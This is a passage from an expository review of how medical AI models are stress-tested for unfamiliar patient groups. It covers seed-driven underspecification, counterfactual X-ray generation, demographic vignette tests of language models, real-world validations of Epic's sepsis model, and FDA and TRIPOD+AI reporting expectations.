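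Other groups had no clear description. Nothing in the metadata distinguished group A6, where the model detected 22% of enlarged hearts. Groups A4 and A14 both contained many patients with medical devices, but the model detected 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. The groups also changed with the image model. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images, four groups were linked to lung disease, up from none, and a group of older patients appeared. The gaps were similar in size overall.

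Even a convincing description of a group can be wrong. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) asked people to describe groups found by two search algorithms, including DOMINO, which the chest X-ray study adapted, and then tested whether the descriptions were correct. As *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) summarizes the problem, a model that does badly on a discovered group often does not do badly on all the images that fit the group's description. If the group appears to be "people with pacemakers", the model may do badly on only a few of them. AFISP avoids this mistake because it measures performance on every patient who fits a rule.

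Bissoto's team argues that groups without a description are still useful. Software can assign a new X-ray to a group before anyone knows the diagnosis, and send it to a specialist if the model has done badly on that group. This kind of warning, which novelty scores often fail to give, would be based on measured errors instead of unfamiliarity. It would add little for a group like A5, because the model's high score already identifies most of the patients. It would be more valuable for a group like A6, where the model misses most enlarged hearts and neither the score nor the record gives a doctor a reason to look again.

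## Tests with altered patient data and retrained models

When an audit finds that a model works less well for women than for men, sex may not be the cause. The women may also be older or have different diseases. Researchers can isolate a cause by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. They can retrain a model from a different random starting point, redraw an X-ray as if another scanner had taken it, or rewrite a case description so that only the patient's sex differs. The weakness of altering data is that the result doesn't describe a real patient. A heart rate multiplied by 10,000 only has to imitate a recording error, but a redrawn X-ray has to look real, and flaws in it can also change the prediction.

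### Models that differ only in random seed

Training a neural network typically starts from random weights and goes through the training patients' data in random order. A number called the random seed determines both. Developers usually pick the seed arbitrarily, because models trained with different seeds score about the same on ordinary test patients.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that such models can still behave differently on unfamiliar data. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. Suppose two warning signs always occur together in the training hospital, and a model calculates the log-odds of death as

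−1 + a × (first sign) + b × (second sign)

where each sign is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Every model in which a and b add up to 2 makes the same predictions there: a 73% risk for patients with both signs and 27% for patients with neither. At a new hospital, staff never record the second sign. A patient with the first sign now gets a risk of 73% if a = 2 and b = 0, 50% if both are 1, and 27% if a = 0 and b = 2. No test on patients from the first hospital could have told these models apart.

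Misleading training data cause a different kind of failure from underspecification. Surgeons often draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, for example, and one published model relied heavily on the ink. Any model trained on such images should tend to make the same mistake, whereas underspecified models fail to different degrees. D'Amour and colleagues therefore looked for a wide spread in performance between models as well as a drop in the average.

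### Kidney injury and the timing of blood tests

One clinical example from D'Amour and colleagues is a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The data came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained 15 versions of the model, using five random seeds for each of three types of recurrent network, a design that processes a record in time order. On ordinary test patients, the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a precision-recall measure, which reflects the share of alarms that are correct at each detection rate.

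Doctors diagnose kidney injury from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Most patients have it measured in the morning as part of a broad set of routine tests. Staff also measure it at other times, often with fewer tests, in patients they are watching closely. A model could therefore learn to treat a creatinine test at midnight as a sign that staff are worried about the patient, whatever the result.

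To check for this, D'Amour and colleagues altered the test patients' records in two ways. They shifted the time of every entry by a fixed number of hours, and then also deleted the blood tests not directly relevant to kidney injury. Kidney injury is about equally common at all times of day in these data, so they expected a model that relied on physiology to make much the same predictions as before.

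Performance fell and the gaps between the 15 versions widened, especially after both changes. The type of network could explain some of that spread, but D'Amour and colleagues also compared two networks of the same type that differed only in random seed. The alterations changed the predicted risks far more in one than in the other. They also moved many predictions across the alarm threshold, mostly at different moments or for different patients in the two networks.

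The average drop is hard to interpret because even an ideal model might do slightly worse on the altered records. Kidney function varies over the day, and the deleted tests also carry information about a patient's health, so the alterations removed some real information. The difference between the two matched networks is better evidence, since both received the same altered records. But the alterations could exaggerate that difference too, because a full set of routine tests at 3 a.m. is unusual, and two models' predictions may differ more for such a record than for a real patient from another hospital.

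The model may not need to rely on timing. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time of day did just as well on ordinary patients. That fits Pike's finding that measurement patterns learned in Boston made no clear difference at other hospitals.

### Retinal scans and skin photographs

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment on real images, so unrealistic alterations could not affect the results. They trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random seed for the last stage of training. AUROC varied more among the versions on 287 images from a type of camera absent from training than on 3,712 ordinary test images. The difference was larger than the smaller sample alone would explain (p = 0.007). Two versions had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the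 new one.

The evidence for skin disease is weaker. Ten versions of a model that classifies skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall, so one version could look fairer than another by chance, because of its random seed. To allow for the small size of some groups, D'Amour and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the skin-type labels among the images and measured how much accuracy varied between versions in the shuffled groups. Accuracy varied more than expected only for type IV, a moderately brown skin tone with 798 images (p = 0.03). The p-values for the other three types tested ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. With four independent tests, the chance of at least one p-value that low is about 11% even if the seed has no special effect on any skin type. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

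A stress test on one trained model is therefore stronger evidence about that model than about the method that produced it. Ulmer and colleagues averaged their results over five training runs, which gives a better estimate of how a method usually performs. But a hospital installs one model, which could perform noticeably better or worse than the average.

Developers could train ten versions and keep the one that does best on the stress test. They would then need to measure its performance on new patients to avoid the winner's curse. A version that does well on one stress test may also not do well on others. In experiments with language and everyday photographs, D'Amour and colleagues found that scores on different stress tests were often only weakly correlated.

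### X-rays altered to imitate another scanner or sex

Retraining can show that models differ, but developers need images from the unfamiliar group to find out how they differ. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) generated such images in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. Developers usually change the brightness, contrast or sharpness of existing images instead. They often make similar changes to the training images, so a model can pass this test and still fail on images from a new scanner.

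Their generator is a form of variational autoencoder, the type of network that Meijerink and colleagues used to score unusual patients. It works in four steps:

1. The generator learns from images labelled with scanner type and, for chest X-rays, the patient's recorded sex. It doesn't receive any diagnoses.
2. It converts a real image into a set of numbers from which, together with those labels, it can approximately rebuild the image.
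3. The researchers change one label, such as the scanner's manufacturer.
4. The generator rebuilds the image from the same numbers and the new label. The patient's anatomy should stay largely the same, while features associated with the scanner change.

Stammel and colleagues tested the method on models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and models that grade breast density in mammograms. They trained each model on images from one group only, such as X-rays from Philips scanners, and measured how much its performance changed on altered images and on real images from the other group. For the chest X-rays, they matched the real images to the original test set by age and the share of patients with pneumonia, so that neither could explain the change.

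The measure for chest X-rays was average precision, which is high when a model ranks true cases near the top, and the measure for mammograms was AUROC. The error in the table is the average gap between the predicted and the actual change, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Alteration | Correlation with real change | Correct direction | Kendall's tau | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-ray | 0.93 | 100% | 0.49 | 0.017–0.032 |
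| Recorded sex, chest X-ray | 0.85 | 83% | 0.70 | 0.011–0.013 |
| Both, chest X-ray | 0.95 | 100% | 0.83 | 0.003–0.032 |
| Scanner, mammogram | 0.69 | 96% | 0.53 | 0.003–0.031 |

The best of the simple alterations had correlations of only 0.30 for scanner and about 0.47 for sex. The simple alterations also usually had larger errors than the generator, but blurring did about as well for one chest scanner, and most of them did slightly better for one mammography scanner.

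The correlation of 0.93 for chest scanners is less impressive than it looks. Performance fell on Philips images and rose on images from the other manufacturer, IDC, so the results form two clusters, and a test that gets the clusters right will have a high correlation. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs put in the right order minus the share put in the wrong order, is more informative. There were 18 models, nine tested on each scanner, which makes 153 pairs. In 81 of them, the two models were tested on different scanners. If every model did worse on Philips and better on IDC, the generated images put all 81 in the right order. Guessing the order of the other 72 would then give a tau of about 81/153 = 0.53, and the actual figure was 0.49. The method apparently predicted which scanner would reduce performance, but not which model would perform best on it, which is what a hospital choosing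 between models needs to know.

### Why changes between the sexes were harder to predict

Changing the recorded sex gave a lower correlation than changing the scanner, and the wrong direction for about one model in six, but the average error was smaller and the ranking of models was better. Stammel and colleagues attribute the lower correlation and wrong directions to the real changes, which were smaller and more variable for sex. An error of 0.012 hardly matters when performance falls by 0.10, but it can reverse the sign of a change of 0.01.

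It is also less clear what the alteration represents. Recorded sex correlates with anatomy, but it may also correlate with how staff took the images, and the generator can copy both kinds of difference. Stammel and colleagues therefore don't interpret the result as a pure effect of biological sex.

Flaws in the generated images could bias the test either way. If the generator misses part of what makes a scanner different, the test will understate the drop in performance. This probably happened with the mammograms, where the predicted drop was too small, particularly for one older scanner. If the generator leaves traces of its own, such as slight blurring, the test could overstate the drop. Running images through the generator without changing any label would show how much damage it does by itself.

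More seriously, the generator may remove signs of pneumonia, since it never learned which features indicate disease. The test would then mark the model wrong for missing signs no longer in the image. Stammel and colleagues list an assessment by radiologists as future work.

The generator also had to be trained on images from the scanners and patients it was meant to imitate. The method can save developers from collecting diagnoses for a new group, but they can't use it to test a model on a scanner from which they have no images.

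### Changing only the patient's demographics

Withholding a group from training is rarely possible with large language models. Their developers usually don't disclose the training data, so outsiders can't confirm that a group is missing from it. This complicates comparisons with conventional models. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found that language models were more robust than conventional ones to distribution shifts and missing data in emergency triage, where staff decide how urgently each patient needs care. One possible reason is that the language models' training data covered the kinds of patients missing from the conventional models' training data.

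Researchers give a language model a vignette (a short case description) and change only the patient's stated demographics. This tests whether the model uses those details, not whether it is less accurate for a group. If women with a disease tend to have different symptoms from men, a model may miss the disease in real women and still pass, because the vignette gives both sexes the same symptoms.

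*LLM-Guided Pain Management* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest of these studies, tested ten language models on 1,000 cases of acute pain, half of them in cancer patients. A language model wrote the cases and two doctors checked them. Each case had 34 versions: a control that identified the person only as a "patient", and 33 that added details such as race, income, housing, sexual orientation or gender identity. Every model answered ten questions about each version, for a total of 3.4 million answers.

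For cases without cancer, the odds of an opioid recommendation relative to the control were:

| Patient described as | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Black and homeless | 1.73 |
| Homeless, race not stated | 1.64 |
| White and homeless | 1.61 |
| Low-income | 0.78 |
| Middle-income | 0.72 |

Housing had a much larger effect on the odds than race, which made little difference among homeless patients, although Omar and colleagues emphasise the results for Black patients.

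The odds ratios also make the differences sound larger than they are. The models recommended opioids for 37.7% of the control cases without cancer and for 41.0% when the patient was Black and homeless. Calculated directly from those percentages, the odds ratio is 1.15. The published 1.73 comes from a regression that probably gives each case its own baseline. If most cases get the same answer in every version, a large change in the odds for the borderline ones has little effect on the total. For cancer patients the share rose from 79.5% to 84.8%. (The study's abstract mentions shares above 90%, but 84.8% is the highest in its table of results.)

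The models' assessments of patients changed more than their treatment recommendations. The average risk score, which combines addiction, drug-seeking and failure to follow treatment, rose from 2.8 to 4.3 when patients without cancer were described as homeless. But the models assigned almost the same pain scores to every group.

Another 2025 study led by Omar tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, producing more than 1.7 million answers. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes.

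In an earlier study, GPT-4 and Gemini suggested the same opioid treatment regardless of race or sex, according to Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences*. This may be compatible with the pain study, where the largest effects on opioids came from housing and income.

### The effect of rewording

Language models can change their answers after almost any change to the text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1% of its answers. Without the paraphrase result, the gender-swap result would look like strong evidence of gender bias.

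Yang and colleagues then re-examined an earlier set of tests, MedPerturb, which had concluded that language models were more sensitive to gender and writing style than doctors were. They compared each alteration with a paraphrase that changed about the same amount of text, because the amount changed can affect the answers. On one triage question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% when paraphrases changed 5% of the text to 14% when they changed 60%. Only 5 of 120 comparisons were significant. All five involved adding expressive language, such as exclamations, and none involved gender.

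These results don't prove that gender has no effect. MedPerturb has only 100 cases, too few to detect a small difference, and a paraphrase can change the medical meaning, which makes the comparison too strict. The method does detect large effects. When Yang and colleagues asked two models whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of one model's answers and 96% of the other's.

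The criticism applies only partly to the pain study. Yang and colleagues' percentages count changes in both directions. If rewording turns seven answers in 100 from yes to no and seven from no to yes, 14% have changed but the overall share of yes answers has not. Omar and colleagues measured that share, so random effects of wording should mostly cancel out over 1,000 cases. But they added the same description to every case in a version, so any side effect of those words would not cancel out. Extra length can't be the whole explanation, because some descriptions raised the share of opioid recommendations and others lowered it. A better control than the bare word "patient" would have been a version with an irrelevant detail, such as the statement Yang and colleagues added in some tests that a family member had come to the appointment.

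*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) builds a similar control into 9,346 pairs of emergency cases. The main test changes both the patient's gender and first name. Separate tests change only the gender, or replace the name with another typical of the same gender and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. If replacing the name this way changes the triage decision as often as changing the gender does, gender is probably not the reason for the changes.

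Vignettes can also be unrealistic in ways that paraphrasing doesn't correct. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds a single labelled line to each case, such as one stating that the patient has no insurance. Doctors tend to note such facts when they matter, so an isolated line may get more weight than the same fact would in a full hospital record. The test could also underestimate the effect of a patient's circumstances, because a real record may contain many clues to them, including an address, a preferred language and a history of missed appointments, which together could have a larger effect than one line.

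A changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, since a doctor might reasonably plan different follow-up for a patient with nowhere to store medicines. Omar and colleagues compared the models' answers with the same models' answers to the control. This comparison shows that housing affected the recommendations, but it does not show which recommendation was better for the patient.

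## Evidence from deployed systems and reporting rules

The experiments described so far mostly used old records and models that no hospital relied on. Finding out whether the same failures occur in practice requires studying models that doctors use. One of the best documented is the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, whose software holds the records of more than 325 million patients, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every few minutes. Each hospital sets the minimum score that triggers an alert.

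### The first version at Michigan

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts for 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

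Epic and Michigan measured different things, so this doesn't show that Michigan's patients were unfamiliar to the model. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone and timed the onset of sepsis differently.

A model's measured performance can depend heavily on the time window in which its predictions are counted. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, evaluated the same model in three ways on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 when they stopped at the first sign that staff were already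 testing for or treating it. In 85% of sepsis cases, that sign came before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

The two lower figures may be somewhat too pessimistic because Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while a typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours and so had many more chances to get a high score.

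### Nine hospitals

A later study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The Epic sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be hard to tell apart from the other problems of very sick patients.

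Patel and colleagues obtained the figures for each of the nine hospitals. AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 and had a correlation of −0.80 with the sepsis rate. But that correlation depends on two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis and AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56. Among the other seven, it is only −0.21. Nine hospitals are also too few to separate the effect of sepsis rates from that of cancer or other illnesses, which are probably more common where sepsis is.

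The study also can't separate patients who were rare in the training data from patients whose outcomes are hard to predict. Epic trained the model on data from three health care organisations it hasn't named, so outsiders can't check whether cancer patients, for example, were rare in that data.

### The revised model

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses decision trees and can be adjusted to each hospital's past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. These figures come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. To compare the health systems, the study set each one's alert threshold so that the model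 caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Threshold needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The original model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 across sites, and the revised model scored higher on the same patients at every site. But the differences between hospitals remain, and a threshold that suits Emory would miss many more cases in Michigan.

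All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients before using it, but it still performed worse at the two with more sepsis and sicker patients. This suggests that much of the variation in performance between hospitals, probably including some of the variation in the original model's performance, comes from how hard the patients are to rank by risk.

Epic advises hospitals to disregard the model's scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores are too variable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site, so the AUROCs in the table leave out many cases for which the model gave no usable warning.

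### Differences within a hospital system

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained copy of the revised model against three definitions of sepsis at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. The model was trained on Sepsis-3, which is common in research. SEP-1 is the basis for hospital quality reporting, and the Adult Sepsis Event is a stricter definition for public health surveillance. The table shows the AUROC for each definition.

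| Patients | Encounters | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 198,494 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Emergency visit, not admitted | 135,163 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Admitted from the emergency department | 43,247 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Admitted directly | 8,983 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Admitted after surgery | 9,704 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The overall score of 0.89 for Sepsis-3 is higher than the score for any group of admitted patients. About 70% of the patients without sepsis had gone home from the emergency department, and a model can fairly easily assign them a lower risk than seriously ill patients. The 0.75 figure is more relevant to a doctor deciding which admitted patients to worry about. The same effect may have raised the scores at Emory and MetroHealth, where the median encounter lasted about five hours or less, compared with roughly a day in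 Michigan and Oregon.

An audit by sex and race would have found little difference in AUROC. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was 0.90 for women and 0.88 for men, and between 0.88 and 0.92 for every racial group. It varied much more with severity of illness. For predictions of sepsis within eight hours, it was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where patients' risks are more alike.

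Changing the definition of sepsis can reverse which group a model performs better in. The model ranked risk more accurately among surgical patients than among those admitted from the emergency department under Sepsis-3, but less accurately under the Adult Sepsis Event. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because the surgical group had about 200 cases under each definition and its 95% intervals (0.80–0.86 and 0.55–0.64) are far apart. Subgroup audits that used different definitions could therefore reach opposite conclusions about these patients.

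Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the revised model at three other Boston-area hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69. With a single alert threshold for all ages, the model caught 67% of sepsis cases in the older group and 35% in the younger one, but it also raised false alarms for 32% of the older patients without sepsis, compared with 0.8% of the younger ones. The training data presumably included many older people, so this gap probably has a different cause from the similar gaps in the withheld-group experiments.

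These hospitals used Epic's general version, without local training. Its overall AUROC was 0.86, not far below the 0.89 of the locally trained version at Mass General Brigham. The two studies calculated their scores somewhat differently, but their results don't suggest that the model performs much worse in a hospital it was not trained for.

### Repeated alerts

An AUROC calculated per patient does not show how often staff receive an alert. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also tested how well the model's score at each hour predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The average AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one. Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues found higher AUROCs, between 0.75 and 0.86, for predictions over the next four to twelve hours. One likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues compared only patients who had been in hospital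 for the same length of time. Because most sepsis begins early in the stay, a model could do well on pooled hours simply by giving new arrivals higher scores, which would not help it in their test.

Many hospitals silence further alerts for several hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC fell to 0.53, because early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis blocked alerts that would have been useful. Experiments on stored records usually miss this kind of failure, because it comes from how the hospital uses the model.

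### When an alert changes the outcome

When a model is in use, doctors act on its predictions and can change the outcomes it predicted, a problem that experiments on old records avoid. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 30% risk of death for each of 100 patients, and its alerts lead to treatment that prevents a third of the deaths. Only 20 patients die, so the model appears to have overstated the risk. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, warn that this effect makes deployed models hard to evaluate. Treatment can also distort comparisons between groups. If staff respond faster to alerts for younger patients, the model will seem to give more false alarms for them.

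*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends models that estimate what would happen to a patient under a specific treatment. Such models need data from randomised trials, or careful adjustment for the reasons doctors treated some patients and not others.

With sepsis, the error can also go the other way. A patient meets the Sepsis-3 definition only if staff order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert may prompt them to do both, which helps create the diagnosis it predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, but they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced. The four systems had also used alerts from the old version, so staff were already accustomed to them.

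A hospital can avoid feedback from alerts by running the model silently, so that nobody sees the scores. Mass General Brigham and the hospitals in Tuttle and colleagues' study did this. Their AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.86 fall within the range that Wong and colleagues found with live alerts, so feedback is probably not the main reason the revised model looks good.

Even when a model runs silently, with its predictions hidden from clinicians, it can still draw on signs that doctors already suspect a disease. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. But it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. In their discussion, they nevertheless describe no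 significant loss of performance before clinical recognition. Wong and colleagues found that the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, blood cultures or lactate.

### COVID-19 as a real test

The pandemic provided a natural version of the new-disease experiment. Before COVID-19 existed, Epic had developed another model, the Deterioration Index, which predicts which patients on ordinary wards will die or need intensive care. In one Michigan study listed by Patel and colleagues, its AUROC was 0.80 both for 607 patients with COVID-19 and for 21,740 patients without it. Another study of 392 COVID-19 patients there found 0.79, but a study of 500 patients elsewhere found only 0.63.

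A disease missing from the training data did not necessarily make the model worse at ranking patients. In Amsterdam, a detector had easily separated COVID-19 patients from others, but a similar warning in Michigan would have flagged patients whom this model ranked as well as it ranked the others. The same score may still have meant a very different risk in the two groups, because about 21% of the COVID-19 patients deteriorated, compared with 4% of the others.

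### Subgroup results for approved devices

The Epic models have had unusually many independent evaluations. For most medical AI, buyers depend on what the manufacturer publishes, which rarely includes information about subgroups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* cites a review of devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Fewer than 4% provided information on race or ethnicity, fewer than 1% on socioeconomic factors and fewer than 19% on age subgroups.

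Other reviews found similar results. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that the demographics of test patients were reported for 4.5% of devices, and any assessment of bias for 8.7%, mostly by sex and age. Reporting has since improved from this very low level. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that race or ethnicity was reported for 15.5% of the 168 devices the FDA authorised in 2024. Even that figure overstates how often performance is reported by race, because a report can include the number of Black patients in a test without including how well the device worked for them.

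Many devices have no public results for any patients. Applied Radiology's *Gaps in Clinical Data for FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study of 903 devices, only 55.9% of which had public clinical performance data when the FDA cleared them. Manufacturers may have given the agency results that the public summaries omit, but hospitals can't use those results without access to them.

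The problem also exists in Japan. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of the products it examined there had reported results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three had reported results by scanner manufacturer. One of these, a lung nodule detector, found 65% of nodules in scans from GE machines and 69% in scans from Canon machines.

### What the guidelines ask for

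Three documents set expectations for subgroup analysis. None requires a test on a group absent from the training data, and none limits how much performance may differ between groups.

Under the TRIPOD+AI checklist, published in 2024, researchers should report a prediction model's performance for key subgroups, with confidence intervals. When they test a model on new data, they should also compare the distribution of important predictors with that in the development data. Ulmer and colleagues made a similar comparison with Welch's t-test, but the checklist does not specify a test or cutoff. Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues both followed TRIPOD+AI and published subgroup results.

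PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a tool for judging whether the choice of patients, predictors, outcome or analysis in such studies could have biased the results or made them irrelevant to the patients a model is meant for. A reviewer could use it to criticise a model for adults that was tested only on young men, but it does not require anyone to test the model on women or older men.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers describe the patients in their training and test data and show how well the device works in relevant subgroups. FDA guidance is not legally binding, whether draft or final, but the agency is likely to question a manufacturer that ignores it. FDA staff were also among Subbaswamy's co-authors on AFISP, a method for finding subgroups that nobody specified in advance.

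A universal limit on performance gaps between groups would be a mistake. The sepsis model's AUROC was 0.14 lower in intensive care than in the emergency department at Mass General Brigham, and banning such gaps would mainly penalize developers for testing on very sick patients. A requirement to test models on groups withheld from training is easier to defend, because hospitals usually can't run that test themselves.
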